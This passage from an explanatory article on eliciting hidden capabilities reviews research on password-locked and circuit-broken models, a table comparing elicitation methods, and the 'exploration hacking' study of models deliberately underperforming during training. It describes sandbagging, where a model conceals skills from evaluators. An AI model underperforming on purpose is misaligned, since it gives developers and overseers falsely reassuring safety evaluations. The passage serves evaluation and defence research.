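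Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the programming skill but did poorly in mathematics, because the model, imitating a weak model, produced too few correct answers to reinforce. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried a continuous reward instead of a binary one, which sped up training somewhat but did not significantly change the results.

These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it would be on an unexplained plateau. The researchers knew the skill existed and had trained the model to perform it well whenever the password appeared. A naturally neglected skill might be harder to bring out. The method also can't test how well evaluators would detect a skill the model has yet to learn.

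Later work extended these tests to larger models and found cases where fine-tuning does badly. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested a new method on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the method recovered about as much capability as fine-tuning. On separately released models, it closed 94–99% of the gap for two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B.

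*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* compared several elicitation methods on Mistral models that concealed a skill, either with a password or through a technique called circuit-breaking. The table gives accuracy after elicitation.

| Method | Password, base model | Password, instruct model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, instruct model |
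|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| The paper's own weight-level method | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the password-locked models, five examples in the prompt worked far better than full fine-tuning, but fine-tuning worked far better on the circuit-broken base model. Fine-tuning results also varied widely on the password-locked base model, with a standard deviation of 17 points over five trials. An evaluator who used only one of these methods could badly underestimate some of the models, so trying several and taking the best result is safer.

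A model might also underperform deliberately during training, which could make an evaluation falsely reassuring. However, in *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on ordinary worked examples quickly recovered the skills that their test models suppressed.

### Elicitation before a release

In 2024, major developers already planned to use fine-tuning when evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, according to Greenblatt and colleagues, who cite safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When Anthropic evaluated Claude 3 for biological and cyber risks, for instance, it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their own results with weaker demonstrators limit what such an evaluation can show.

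Developers have since begun to use reinforcement learning for the same purpose, as Jang and colleagues describe. If a dangerous skill does not appear even after this training, the developer has a stronger safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe to deploy).

A misread plateau could do the most damage in capability evaluation. Evaluators who commit to training a model before judging it must still decide what to conclude if the training stalls. Suppose they reward partial progress on a dangerous task, and the score levels off at 0.6 with no full solutions. They might report that reinforcement learning had failed to bring out the skill. That conclusion would have been wrong for the HAS puzzles but might have been right for the PREPEND puzzles.

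The easiest check evaluators can make before they treat a plateau as a limit is to sample the base model and earlier checkpoints as well as the final one, with varied prompts and room for long answers. They can also fine-tune on a few good demonstrations, or supply the opening of a solution and see whether the model finishes it. If full solutions turn up even rarely, a training run with an all-or-nothing reward is worthwhile. If none turn up, a few worked solutions or easier related tasks would be a better test.

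No set of checks can prove that a skill is out of reach, but evaluators can state how many attempts, demonstrations and training steps they gave the model without success, and which rewards they used. A developer could then compare that effort with what a determined user, or someone who had stolen the weights, could put in.
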